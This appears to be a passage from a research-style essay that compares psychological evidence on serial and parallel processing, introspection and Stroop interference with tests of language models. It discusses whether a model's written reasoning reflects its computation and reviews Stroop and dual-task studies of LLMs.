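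The capacity coefficient compares the actual gain with what such a race would produce:

C(t) = ln S_AB(t) ÷ [ln S_A(t) + ln S_B(t)].

Here S_AB(t) is the chance that a person has not yet responded by time t when both signals are present, and S_A(t) and S_B(t) are the chances with one signal alone. Suppose people have responded to half of the single signals by 500 ms. If each process runs as fast with both signals present as it does alone, 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%, of the double signals should still be unanswered. The coefficient is then 1, which means unlimited capacity. If 40% are unanswered, the coefficient is 0.66, and processing each signal slows processing of the other. It rises to 1.66 if 10% are unanswered, which means that processing each signal speeds up processing of the other.

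The coefficient alone can't show whether a system is serial or parallel. A serial system that responds to the first target it checks gains nothing from a second one, so 50% of trials would still have no response and the coefficient would be 0.5. The parallel system from the mimicry example, which processes both items at half speed, also has a coefficient of 0.5.

A clear gain from extra targets is more informative, because it counts against the standard serial model. In *Parallel and Serial Processes in Visual Search* (2007), Thornton and Gilden tested for this gain in 29 tasks where people looked for a target among one, two or four items. On some trials, every item was a target. People who check items in parallel should get faster on these trials as the number of targets grows, but people who check one item at a time should not, because the first item they check is always a target. Thornton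 and Gilden compared the response times and errors with simulations of both kinds of search. Limited-capacity parallel processing explained most of the tasks better, including many that psychologists had considered serial, but one group of tasks did look serial. In their earlier experiments with moving objects, extra targets helped except when people had to judge the direction of rotation.

Thornton and Gilden also had to consider how a serial process might benefit from extra targets. If people always check a favourite position first, more targets make it more likely that one will be there. The researchers therefore varied where the items appeared and found no sign of such an effect.

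Words are harder to process together than colours. In *Negative effects of redundant targets*, White, Palmer and colleagues (2026) showed people one or two written words and asked about either their colour or their meaning. A second target made people faster at judging colour, so the standard serial model fails for colour. It made them slower at judging meaning, which a serial model can explain if people sometimes miss a target. Suppose someone judges words one at a time, takes 400 ms for each and overlooks 5% of targets. With two targets, they will sometimes miss the first and find the second after 800 ms. With one target, a miss is an error and is left out of the average. The average time for correct responses is therefore 400 ms with one target and about 419 ms with two.

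Even so, White and colleagues don't claim to have shown that people read words serially, because some parallel models with limited capacity also predict slower responses to two targets. *Evidence from partially valid cueing that words are processed serially* (2022) makes the serial explanation more plausible. It reports that when people judged the meaning of two briefly shown words, they managed one and could only guess at the other, but they could judge the colours of two words almost as well as one. This fits Kahneman and Chajczyk's explanation of Stroop dilution, but it doesn't show how people process a word and its own ink colour.

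### Using both the word and the colour

Eidels, Townsend and Algom (2010) tested that case directly in *Comparing perception of Stroop stimuli in focused versus divided attention paradigms*. In four experiments, they gave the same people the same coloured words with two sets of instructions. One was to do the usual Stroop task, and the other was to look for redness in either the word or the ink. In the second task, RED in red ink contains two targets, while RED in green ink and GREEN in red ink each contain one.

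The Stroop task produced the usual interference, and the results supported the traditional explanation that the word disturbs the processing of the colour. When people could use both the word and the colour, the results instead supported parallel processing without interference. Eidels and colleagues say the two findings seem to contradict each other, and they challenge theorists to find one model that explains both. Eidels later tried to do this with an independent race model.

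This result is strong evidence against the argument from Stroop interference. If interference came from a fixed inability to process a word and a colour together, it should have appeared in both tasks. It seems more likely that the instructions change how the two processes affect each other, or which of them can trigger a response. People might instead process the word and colour in parallel when both are useful and one after the other when they have to ignore the word. But that would need separate evidence, and it would be strange for people to start taking turns between the two when they have no use for the word.

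### What the tests assume

The contrasts work only if each manipulation affects one process and not the other, an assumption psychologists call selective influence. A Stroop experiment can easily violate it because the word and the colour share the ink. For example, printing GREEN in paler red makes the colour harder to recognise, but it may also make the word harder to read. If it does, the contrast mixes the effects of two changes and could be positive, negative or zero for reasons unrelated to whether the processes run in series or in parallel.

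The parallel system from the mimicry example violates selective influence as well, even if the experimenter's manipulation directly changes only the item it targets. Suppose slowing an item doubles the work it needs. The system always runs at the same total speed, so it takes 200 ms on average with neither item slowed, 300 with one and 400 with both. The contrast is zero, as for a serial system, because B gets full speed only once A has finished, so slowing A also delays B. Townsend's proof that parallel processes give a negative contrast doesn't apply, because these processes are not independent.

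Townsend describes tests that try to tell serial from parallel processing by interrupting people before they finish and examining their errors. A serial process should leave at most one item partly processed, whereas a parallel one can leave several. In one such test, people briefly see a row of letters. If they mistake several of them for similar-looking letters on the same trial, more often than guessing would explain, they had probably taken in part of each. But a process that switches rapidly between items would produce the same errors, so they don't establish that the processing was parallel.

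A contrast of zero may also mean that the experiment was too small. The contrast combines four averages, so its standard error is twice that of any one of them. If response times vary with a standard deviation of 150 ms, an experimenter needs about 1,300 trials in each of the four conditions for a true contrast of −17 ms to be two standard errors from zero. With 100 trials per condition, the standard error is 30 ms, and a parallel process would often be mistaken for a serial one. Both manipulations must also have a clear effect individually. If slowing A has no effect on response times, the contrast is zero whether processing is serial or parallel.

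Because every method has weaknesses of this kind, Townsend recommends combining several, and expects the answer to vary from task to task. In one set of experiments Townsend reviews, people seemed to match simple patterns in parallel but complex ones serially.

### What a tester of language models can copy

Anyone testing a language model could easily repeat Sternberg's mistake and infer serial processing from a result that parallel processing also predicts. Suppose a model must answer without writing any reasoning, and it gets 95% of problems right when they contain two sums but only 60% when they contain six. Its accuracy could fall because it does the sums one after another and runs out of layers, or because it does them all at once with less capacity for each.

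*Experimental Discrimination of the World's Simplest and Most Antipodal Models* separates architecture from capacity, stopping rule and dependence, three properties that researchers often confuse with it. *Serial processing of proximity groups and similarity groups* (2024) describes the double-factorial paradigm, an experimental design for measuring all four properties. The design combines one-target and two-target trials with manipulations that slow each process separately.

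The same properties matter in a language model, which may both recall and calculate the answer to 24 ÷ 3. If either route is enough, a tester who disables recall may see no change in the answer and, by misjudging the stopping rule, wrongly conclude that the model never used recall. If disabling recall also damages the calculation, the routes are not independent or the intervention was not selective, and the model will seem to rely on recall more than it does.

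A tester can choose experiments for a language model the way the psychologists did, but can't simply reuse their formulas, because a model has no response time of the human kind and the tester would need another measure. Before running the test with two and six sums, the tester should work out what accuracy to expect from parallel processing with limited capacity. Accuracy would drop just as it would with serial processing, so the tester needs a different experiment, such as one that makes each of two sums harder separately and checks whether the losses add up. The tester also has to work out in advance what adding up would mean on the new measure, because the chance of getting two independent sums both right is the product of their separate accuracies, whether the model does them in turn or together.

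## Whether written reasoning is like a human self-report

The argument from Stroop interference also assumes that people's reports of their own thinking miss how they process information, and that written reasoning is like such a report. The Stroop task is poorly suited to testing the first assumption, because nobody has settled whether people process the word and the colour one after the other. Psychologists have a stronger case for a stage that handles one task at a time when people do two tasks almost simultaneously, and they have asked people doing this what they noticed.

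### A delay missing from people's estimates

In a typical experiment, a person hears a high or low tone and presses one of two buttons with the left hand. A plus or minus sign then appears, and they press one of two buttons with the right hand. If the sign appears 50 ms after the tone, people take a few hundred milliseconds longer to respond to it than if it appears a second after the tone, but their response to the tone hardly changes. Psychologists call this delay the psychological refractory period effect.

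The usual explanation is the central-bottleneck model, which divides each task into recognising the signal, choosing a response and making it. The first and last stages can overlap with any stage of another task, but a person can choose only one response at a time. Suppose the stages take 100, 150 and 100 ms, and the sign appears 50 ms after the tone. The person recognises the tone by 100 ms and chooses a response to it by 250 ms. They recognise the sign by 150 ms but can't start choosing a response to it until 250 ms. The second response therefore comes at 500 ms, 450 ms after the sign appeared. Without the wait it would have taken 350 ms.

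This is better evidence for serial processing than Stroop interference is, because the delay occurs in the second task and shrinks as the gap between the signals grows. It still isn't proof, since a parallel process with limited capacity would produce much the same delay if nearly all of that capacity went to the tone.

Corallo, Sackur and colleagues (2008), in *Limits on Introspection*, asked 13 people to estimate their response time after every trial by marking a point on a time scale. When people had only one task, their estimates closely followed their actual times. When they had two, the delay from doing both was completely absent from their estimates. Marti, Sackur and colleagues (2010), in *Mapping introspection's blind spot*, asked ten people for at least four estimates per trial, including the gap between the two signals. Even when both signals appeared at the same moment, people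 put the second about 250 ms after the first. Marti and colleagues concluded that people become aware of the second signal only once they have decided about the first.

In the example above, a person would then notice the sign at 250 ms and report a response time of 250 ms. If the sign came much later, they would notice it straight away and report the full 350 ms. The estimates should therefore get longer as the gap grows, but in both studies they stayed flat. In *Introspective reports of reaction times in dual-tasks reflect experienced difficulty*, Bryce and Bratzke (2014) point this out and suggest that people estimate their times from how hard each task felt. Waiting doesn't make a plus sign any harder to tell from a minus sign, so people who judge by difficulty will leave the wait out of their estimates.

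The 250 ms may partly come from the way people gave their answers. Bratzke, Bryce and Seifried-Dübon (2014), in *Distorted subjective reports of stimulus onsets under dual-task conditions*, note that people reported the gap on a line running from 0 to 1,000 ms. People tend to avoid the ends of a scale, which would make them overestimate short gaps. In an earlier control condition, people who watched the signals without responding misjudged the gaps similarly.

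### Experiments in which people noticed

Whether people notice the delay also seems to depend on which signal comes first. Bratzke and Bryce (2022), in *Subjective estimates of total processing time in dual-tasking*, report six experiments in which people rebuilt each trial on a timeline by placing markers for the signals and the button presses. The timelines reliably showed the delay in the three experiments where a sign or a number came first and the tone second, but not in the three where the tone came first, as it had in most earlier work. Each experiment had only 16 people and nobody did the tasks in both orders, so a replication would be useful, but the results were consistent within each set of three.

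The two psychologists think the difficulty is in remembering the trial. If people instead couldn't become aware of a second signal while busy with the first, it shouldn't matter whether they see or hear it. When the tone comes second, people hear it and then the clicks of the two buttons, and can remember the three sounds as a rhythm. When the tone comes first, they have to remember a mixture of sights and sounds while still doing the tasks. In an earlier experiment, people who only watched replays of someone else's trials could recreate the delay even when the tone came first. That fits the memory explanation, but it would also fit a bottleneck, since people watching a replay have no response to choose. Muffling the clicks would be a better test, because it should make the reports worse only if people rely on the rhythm.

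*Introspection about backward crosstalk in dual-task performance* (Bratzke and Janczyk, 2021) reports the finding that matters most for the argument from Stroop interference. In each of two experiments, 32 people pressed a left or right key to identify a letter. The letter changed colour after 50 or 650 ms, and they pressed a left or right foot pedal to identify the colour. They were slightly slower to press the key when the correct pedal was on the opposite side, so the second task was already affecting the first, which is a form of crosstalk.

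| Effect | Actual | In people's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Delay of the second response, experiment 1 | 348 ms | 110 ms |
| Delay of the second response, experiment 2 | 348 ms | none |
| Crosstalk on the first response, experiment 1 | 27 ms | 18 ms |
| Crosstalk on the first response, experiment 2 | 22 ms | 17 ms |

In the second experiment, people's estimates reflected most of a 22 ms slowing from conflict and none of a 348 ms delay. Bratzke and Janczyk suggest that people have to do something to resolve a conflict, whereas a postponed task just waits. If that is right, people report Stroop-like interference fairly well but miss the serial delay. This result is awkward for the argument, which assumes that interference would expose what reports leave out. The crosstalk also complicates the bottleneck model, because the second response must have begun to form while people were still working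 on the first.

People's reports also depend on the questions they have just answered. Bratzke and Bryce had 16 people estimate their two response times in one half of an experiment and the total length of each trial in the other half. Those who estimated total length first later reported that their second responses were 222 ms slower after a long gap than after a short one, when they were actually faster. The trials with a long gap were longer overall, and people seem to have carried that pattern over from the earlier question.

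### Explaining a choice

The best-known evidence against self-reports is about the reasons people give for their choices. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe a mock consumer survey in which 52 passers-by judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row. People preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had played a part. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people know the results of their thinking but not the process. When people explain a choice, they draw on general theories about why people choose things, such as the idea that someone would prefer a stocking for the quality of its knit.

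In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. On three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give the person the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. People noticed only about 13% of the swaps at the time. Otherwise they explained a choice they had not made, and some mentioned details, such as earrings, that only the woman they had rejected was wearing. This effect, called choice blindness, shows how easily people produce reasons when asked, but it doesn't show that they had no access to their reasons when they chose. They may have had a reason, forgotten it, and trusted the photograph in their hand.

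Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, argued that the accuracy of a report depends on what people have to report and when. Someone who multiplies 47 by 36 aloud might say "1,410" and then "282". These numbers are already in their mind, and saying them requires no theory of how they think. If someone asks them ten minutes later why they split up the 36, they have to remember or guess. Ericsson and Simon thought that the first kind of report was usually reliable and that much of the evidence against self-reports came from the second. The passers-by had probably never paid attention to the position of the stockings, so they had nothing to remember when asked.

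Some evidence also suggests that people can tell serial from parallel processing in their own minds. In *Introspection during short-term memory scanning*, Reyes and Sackur (2018) showed people a list of consonants and then two letters. In one task, people chose the letter that had appeared later in the list, which earlier research suggests they do by searching back from the end. In the other, they chose whichever letter had appeared in the list, which many psychologists now think they do in parallel. After each answer, people marked on a scale how many consonants they had scanned.

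In the first task, people reported scanning more letters when the right answer was further from the end. In the second, the position made no difference in lists of four or six letters, apart from a drop for the last letter, but it did in lists of eight. A third experiment, which mixed the two tasks at random, gave a similar result for lists of six.

These reports look accurate, but people could have produced them without observing the search. Response times statistically accounted for 68% of the effect of position in the first experiment, so people may have inferred a long search partly from a slow answer. They also knew which task they were doing and might have reasoned that judging order means going through the list. *Internal models of visual search are rich, person-specific, and mostly accurate* mentions a study in which people correctly believed that they could search for a distinct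 colour in parallel, but would have to search one item at a time for a combination of features. Anyone with beliefs like these can give a correct report by applying them. The reports are also incorrect if psychologists are wrong about which memory task is parallel, which is possible because serial and parallel models mimic each other so well.

Self-reports therefore miss how people think in some cases but not in others. People may be badly wrong when asked afterwards why they made a choice, but may leave out very little that matters when talking through a multiplication as they do it.

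### Working on paper

A model's written reasoning is more like the multiplication, because the model writes 1,410 and 282 first and can use both numbers to get its answer, 1,692.

*Mind Your Step (by Step)* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which people judged whether two statements contradicted each other. Some had to explain how both statements could be true before judging, and others explained afterwards. Those who explained first were worse at recognising contradictions. Both groups were asked for the same kind of explanation, but only the first group's could affect the judgement.

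Thinking aloud is a fair comparison for written reasoning, but working on paper is closer. A model can look back at its earlier text, while a person has to remember what they said aloud. Another task that Liu and colleagues borrowed from psychology shows the difference. People saw 48 statements about four apartments, for four seconds each, and made worse choices if they deliberated than if they did something else first, probably because they couldn't keep so many statements in mind. Language models got a version with over six times as many statements, all of them still in view, and written reasoning mostly helped. When the apartments differed most, it raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy from 81% to 95%. Llama 3.1 70B did much worse with written reasoning because it often failed to give an answer. A person with the statements on paper would presumably have had the same advantage as the models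 that improved.

People can also write out reasoning on paper to justify an answer they already have. A pupil who knows that 47 × 36 is 1,692 may still write the steps before the answer because the teacher gives marks for them. Post-hoc reasoning in a model could look the same. So seeing written reasoning before an answer shows only that the text could have influenced the answer.

The way developers train models gives some reason to worry that written reasoning may not match the computation behind an answer. A model first learns to predict text written mostly by people, including many worked solutions. It therefore learns what a solution usually looks like, and can write one whether or not its own computation followed those steps. Developers then often train it further by rewarding correct answers. This encourages any text that helps the model reach the answer, whether or not the text accurately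 describes the computation. Suppose a model can get 1,692 by a shortcut, and writes the schoolbook method half the time and the shortcut the other half. If both texts are equally likely to end in the right answer, a reward for the answer favours neither. If a grader also gives credit for clear steps, training will favour the schoolbook version even when the model used the shortcut.

People also learn to explain themselves through imitation and reward. Children copy the explanations they hear, and adults are more likely to accept a reason that makes sense. This would fit Nisbett and Wilson's view that people explain their choices with ready-made theories. Imitation and reward therefore don't distinguish models from people, but they do make a well-written chain of steps weak evidence of how a model reached its answer.

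The most useful difference between a model's written reasoning and a human self-report is that a tester can change a step in the reasoning and rerun the model from exactly that point, a hundred times with the change and a hundred without. A psychologist could alter a person's notes, but couldn't return the person to the same state of mind to see what they would have done without the change. Choice blindness experiments are about as close as psychologists have come. In these, the experimenter changes the record of a person's choice, and the person usually carries on as though the altered choice were their own. Jia and Mu found that models may also accept an altered step.

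### The closer match to introspection

When someone asks a model how it reached an answer it has already given, its explanation is much more like the reports that Nisbett and Wilson criticised. The explanation could be a memory, an inference or a familiar story. When Claude 3.5 Haiku said it had carried the one, it gave the explanation most people would give for a sum, just as the passers-by gave ordinary reasons for preferring a stocking.

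A model's explanation of its answer isn't exactly like a human self-report. If the model wrote out its working first, it can reread the text and summarise it, which is more like consulting notes than introspecting. It may still have access to internal results that never appeared in the text, but a correct explanation doesn't show that it used them, because it could have worked out the explanation from the problem alone.

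Psychologists have the same difficulty with people. Reyes and Sackur, in *Introspective access to implicit shifts of attention*, set two conditions for a fair test of introspection. The person must not know what the experimenter manipulated, or they could reason their way to the right report. The experimenter also needs separate evidence that the manipulation changed the person's thinking. The memory experiments only partly met the first condition, because the instructions told people which task to do.

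Both conditions also apply when a model explains its answers afterward. Suppose a tester slips a hint into a question and later asks the model what influenced its answer. If the model mentions the hint, it may just have reread the question and guessed that the hint mattered. The tester would learn more by making a change inside the model that doesn't show in the text, but would first have to check that the change affects the answer.

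A tester can edit a step of the written reasoning and see whether the model's answer changes. Like an interference test, this doesn't rely on the model's account of itself, but it is far more direct. Neither editing the text nor treating it as a report will show whether the computation inside a forward pass is serial.

### When putting thoughts into words does harm

In people, the contrast between a report and working on paper is not entirely sharp, because describing something can change what a person does next. Liu and colleagues cite a 1990 experiment in which people who had described a face in words were then worse at recognising it. Psychologists call this verbal overshadowing. It seems to affect things that are hard to put into words, and researchers did not find it for spoken statements or logical problems.

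A report about a finished task can affect the next task. In Bratzke and Janczyk's experiments, crosstalk was weaker just after a trial in which the key and pedal had been on opposite sides. The reduction was 37 ms when people gave estimates after every trial and 75 ms when they did so only after every second trial. Stopping to give a report may have disrupted the adjustment from one trial to the next. A model's retrospective explanation can't affect the answer that came before it, but it could affect later answers if it stays in the conversation.

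Liu and colleagues tested whether written reasoning harms models' performance on tasks where verbal thinking harms people's. They adapted six such tasks and gave them to models from 2024, with and without written reasoning. Written reasoning clearly harmed performance on three of the tasks.

In the first, a model saw 15 strings of letters that followed hidden rules and had to decide whether another string followed them too. People often learn to do this without being able to state the rules. Written reasoning reduced GPT-4o's accuracy from 87.5% to 64.4%, and guessing would give 50%. OpenAI's o1-preview, which always reasons before it answers, scored 57.7% on a subset where GPT-4o scored 94.0% without reasoning, although these are different models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly better with reasoning, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

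On the second task, face recognition, all six models did worse when they reasoned in words, though for one the drop could easily have been chance. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 64.0% to 51.2%.

In the third, models had to learn labels for ten vehicles over repeated rounds. One feature predicted the label for eight of the ten, while the licence plate identified each vehicle individually. GPT-4o needed 2.9 rounds on average without written reasoning. With it, the model needed 12.5 and often hadn't learned all the labels when the experiment ended after 15 rounds. It tended to get stuck at eight out of ten, apparently because it kept looking for a general rule. People who have to explain their answers make the same mistake. Explicit instructions to match the licence plates raised performance with reasoning to the level without it.

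Written reasoning did not consistently harm performance on the other three tasks, which involved the contradictory statements, the apartments, and tilting cups of water. On one set of statements, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 53.2% to 93.9% with written reasoning, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's fell from 73.2% to 68.2%. People do better on the cup task if they imagine the movement than if they reason in words, but written reasoning made no significant difference to the models. Liu and colleagues suggest that models have no experience of movement to draw on, so reasoning in words did not replace a better method.

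Three out of six is notable because written reasoning doesn't usually make models' answers worse. The study produced 50 comparisons between answers with and without written reasoning. When Liu and colleagues drew 100,000 random samples of 50 from a collection of 378 comparisons on other tasks, none had a larger average drop in performance. That probably overstates the evidence, because the 50 comparisons come from only six tasks and several models tend to fail on the same one. It is still reasonable to conclude that psychology helped them find tasks on which written reasoning does harm. Liu and colleagues don't claim that models and people think alike, and a shared weakness needn't mean a shared process. Both may do worse with faces, for example, because faces are hard to describe in words.

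These drops are also evidence about post-hoc reasoning. If GPT-4o had already settled on the answers it would have given without reasoning, and had then written steps to fit them, its accuracy should have stayed at 87.5%. Accuracy fell, so at least some of its answers must have changed. The written steps are the obvious cause, but the instruction to reason might have changed the computation before the model wrote anything. A tester could check by keeping the instruction and replacing the reasoning with text from another problem. Unchanged accuracy would be harder to interpret, because the model may have ignored its written steps or relied on them and reached the same answers.

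## Giving interference tasks to a language model

According to the argument from Stroop interference, interference tests could reveal whether a model's reasoning is serial. Researchers have given such tests to well over a hundred models, and most show interference. Psychologists usually measure response time in these tests, but someone testing a language model needs a substitute for it.

### Substitutes for response time

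A person can take longer to answer when GREEN is printed in red ink, but a language model can't take longer over a forward pass. For two questions of the same length, it runs the same layers and does practically the same amount of arithmetic whether or not the word and the colour agree. It can take longer only by writing more, and *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026) reports that response time is almost proportional to the number of tokens. *Quantifying the speed-accuracy trade-off of large language models* timed models on surgery questions. GPT-4o had a median time of 0.2 seconds for both right and wrong answers, whereas OpenAI's o3, which reasons before it answers, took 2.0 seconds when it was right and 2.5 when it was wrong.

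Accuracy is the simplest substitute for reaction time, but it misses any conflict too weak to change the answer. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025) used the flanker task, in which the letters around a target can call for a different response, as in BBCBB. Models were nearly perfect when the surrounding letters caused no conflict, but only about 40–60% accurate when there was conflict. Even when models answered a conflicting string correctly, they gave the right answer a lower probability than they did without conflict.

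A tester who can read these probabilities can measure interference that accuracy hides. Wang (2026), in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, gave models a new definition for a familiar word, such as "doctor" meaning "forest", and then asked for a word related to "doctor". The usual meaning favours "hospital". For comparison, Wang gave the same definition to words with weak associations, such as "class". The measure is the gap

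log P(forest) − log P(hospital),

where P is the probability the model gives to each answer. For one version of Gemma-2-2B, the gap averaged 16.64 with the neutral words and was 8.03 with "doctor", so the interference was 8.61. Without the logarithms, "forest" was about 17 million times as likely as "hospital" after a neutral word, and about 3,000 times as likely after "doctor". A test that scored only the choice between the two answers would have shown no interference at all.

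Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025), in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, came closer to measuring a response time by counting layers. They converted the model's internal state after each layer into probabilities for the next word, as though the model had stopped there, and recorded the layer from which the right answer stayed ahead. This generally happened later when a question had a tempting wrong answer, such as Chicago for the capital of Illinois. On these questions, the mid-sized model OLMo-2 13B tended to favour the wrong city in its middle layers and the capital in its later ones. Although this looks like two successive steps, support for both cities may have been growing from the start, with the capital overtaking the wrong city, much as the two colours compete in Cohen and colleagues' network.

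Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models*, gave conflict tasks, including Stroop, to 47 models of different sizes that can process images. On the simpler tasks, average accuracy fell from 85.2% on congruent trials to 56.7% on incongruent ones, but the largest models did about equally well on both. The researchers treat a model's number of parameters, the values it learns in training, as a counterpart to the time a person has to think. An earlier version of the study, *Machine Psychophysics* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025), explains that psychologists can vary how long people process a stimulus by controlling when they respond, whereas current tests of these models offer no such control.

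Model size is a particularly poor proxy for serial processing. A bigger model usually has more layers, which allow more steps in sequence, and wider layers, which allow more work in parallel. If it resolves a conflict that a smaller model can't, the reason could be the extra layers, the wider layers, or a difference in training.

Researchers can also count the tokens a model writes when it reasons before answering. According to *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, this count predicts how long people take, both on individual problems and on different kinds of task. Longer questions also take people longer to read, but *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) still found a correlation after controlling for question length.

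The length of a model's reasoning only partly matches the time people take. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, compared people with models on visual puzzles and found rank correlations of only 0.16 to 0.30 between people's times and the length of the models' reasoning. Models typically wrote about twice as much on failed attempts as on successful ones, while people working on the same puzzle spent about 27% longer on successful attempts. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, found that setting two models to reason with more effort did not change how well the length of their reasoning matched people's times.

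A worse problem with using length to test written reasoning is that length measures processing only if the writing is part of the processing, which is what the tester wants to find out. A model that had already computed its answer might still write more about a harder problem, because the worked solutions in its training data are longer for harder problems.

### Long lists of coloured words

The best-known Stroop test of language models is by Patel, Wang and Fan (2025), in *Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention*, published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2026. They showed GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet images of one to 40 words and asked for either the words or their ink colours. According to EurekAlert!'s *AI fails classic attention test*, GPT-4o named 91% of the ink colours correctly on lists of five conflicting words, 57% on lists of ten and 15% on lists of 40. Claude's accuracy was stable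 up to 20 words but fell to 24% at 40. When a list mixed matching and conflicting words, accuracy on the conflicting ones fell to nearly zero. Dolan (2026), in *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test*, gives lower figures for 40 words, 1% for GPT-4o and 10% for Claude, which probably come from the mixed lists.

When the models failed, they read out the words instead of naming the colours. They were almost perfect at naming the colours of rows of Xs, so they could evidently recognise the colours and keep their place in a list. This is good evidence that readable words caused the errors.

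Some errors on a long list may have continued an earlier mistake rather than being new cases of interference. A model reads back the answers it has already written, so once it starts giving the words instead of the colours, it may keep doing so. Suppose it has a 3% chance of making this switch at each word and never switches back. On average it would get 91% of a five-word list right, 85% of a ten-word list and 57% of a 40-word list, and most of its errors on the longest list would come from continuing a single mistake. GPT-4o did much worse than that, so the switch must have become more likely on longer lists, or something else went wrong as well. Short lists are better evidence of interference because one mistake can affect fewer later answers. On lists of one or five words, both models performed much as people do, with slightly lower accuracy when the word and colour conflicted.

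GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were also no longer the latest versions when the journal published the study, as TechRadar pointed out. Patel and colleagues found similar results with GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5, but newer models have since replaced those too.

### Models that may have misunderstood the task

*CogBattery* tested 54 models that anyone can download, from families such as Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral. The models' accuracy fell from 92.6% on congruent trials to 55.5% on incongruent ones, a drop of 37 percentage points, compared with five for people. The models answered with the word itself on 37.6% of incongruent trials, and people did so on 4.2%.

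However, the test gave these models the ink colour as a written label, so they had to choose between two pieces of text. A model that receives both the word and the colour as text doesn't have to overcome having more practice at reading words than at naming colours, as people do. If it reports the wrong one, it may have misunderstood which one the tester wanted.

High accuracy on congruent trials doesn't rule this out, because a model can get them right by reporting the wrong item. Suppose 40% of the models always answered with the word and the other 60% never made a mistake. Average accuracy would be 100% on congruent trials and 60% on incongruent ones. That is not far from the real result, even though no model would have had trouble resolving a conflict.

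The nine models with at least 27 billion parameters did much better. Their rate of word answers was 8.9 percentage points above the human rate, compared with 33.4 points for all 54 models, and only four of the nine exceeded the human rate. Larger models may resist interference better, or they may just be better at following instructions.

Checking separately whether a model followed the instructions can reduce the ambiguity. *A Two-Stage Statistical Framework for Evaluating Associative Interference in Large Language Models* (2026) did this in part by measuring interference only in responses that followed the required format. Its task came from the implicit association test, in which people sort words into paired categories that either match a stereotype or go against it. Claude Sonnet 4 was 8.6 percentage points more likely to sort a word as instructed when the pairing matched a stereotype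 about gender and careers. The difference was 1.7 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and very small for GPT-5. Newer models have since replaced all three. Their results varied enough that interference shouldn't be assumed to be a fixed property of language models.

The wording of the question can affect the answers more than the choice of model. Teker, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models*, made 100 images of ten colour words in ten inks and asked six models "What color is the word in this image?" The question is deliberately ambiguous, since "blue" is a reasonable answer when the word BLUE appears in red. Kosmos-2 never named the ink colour when it differed from the word.

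Qwen2-VL-7B got 60.0% of the conflicting images right when a short question asked explicitly for the ink colour, but only 31.1% when a longer instruction also told it to ignore the word. Across further wordings, its accuracy ranged from 24% to 97%. A tester who used only the worst wording would have reported large interference, even though the model could nearly always name the ink when given the best wording.

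Teker and colleagues have better evidence from CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. It chose the caption with the right ink colour for about 20% of conflicting images. This rose to about 78% when they scrambled the letters to make the word meaningless. The captions were of the same kind in both cases, so an ambiguous question can't explain the change. But CLIP dates from 2021, and the six models that answered in words are also several generations old.

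### Two tasks at once

Psychologists find clearer signs of serial processing when people do two tasks at once. In *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026) ran a similar test on five small open models from the Qwen3, Gemma3 and Llama 3.1 families. The models worked on a reasoning problem while also remembering three words, counting how often a keyword appeared or doing arithmetic. The figures are average accuracy on the reasoning problem.

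| Main problem | No second task | Memory | Counting | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths word problem | 88.3% | 88.5% | 82.2% | 85.1% |
| Following a chain of facts | 97.2% | 95.9% | 94.8% | 94.3% |
| Completing an analogy | 45.0% | 38.5% | 40.8% | 38.6% |

Adding a second task usually lowered the model's accuracy somewhat. Psychologists find a different effect in people, a delay that depends on the time between two signals, whereas a model receives both tasks in the same prompt. The loss of accuracy could mean that the tasks shared a limited capacity, that one disturbed the other, or that the prompt had become more confusing. When Gupta and colleagues kept a single task but shuffled the sentences of several maths problems together, accuracy fell from 89.5% to 55.1%, so confusing presentation alone can lower accuracy far more than a second task did.

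A fairer baseline is what a model would achieve if the tasks didn't affect each other. *Step-by-step analogical reasoning in humans and neural networks* (Russin, Kim and colleagues, 2025), the word-analogy study that linked interference to sequential reasoning in people, used such a baseline. For example, a model that solves 80% of analogies individually should solve both of two unrelated ones about 64% of the time. Two of the study's three best models, Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 8B, did worse than their baselines. That is evidence that the analogies interfered with each other, but it doesn't show whether the models worked on them together or in turn.

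### Models that write steps or run code

A model may name the ink colours correctly after writing out some steps or running a program. In an interview with Dolan, Patel argues that this avoids the test, which is meant to show whether a model can suppress its habit of reading. People can also cheat at the Stroop task by removing the need to suppress reading, for example by blurring their vision so that they can't read the words. Some of the models that Patel's team studied occasionally ran code, and they tended to get everything right when they did.

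Russin and colleagues start from a theory that people resolve interference by working in sequence. If two ideas interfere when held in mind together, dealing with them one at a time should help. They gave 26 people puzzles in which each of two analogies could pair with the wrong words, and let them press keys to colour the words according to either possible reading. People switched between the colourings more often when misleading similarities were strong. Those who spent more time on the correct colouring also did better, though they may already have worked out which reading was right.

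The theory has less support in models. Russin and colleagues found that the same misleading similarities interfered with their best models' answers, but asking the models for written steps gave inconclusive results. When they told models to write out each possible reading before answering, the models did worse. They suggest that working in sequence helps only when it focuses on the right relationships, since people who spent longer on the wrong colouring also showed more interference.

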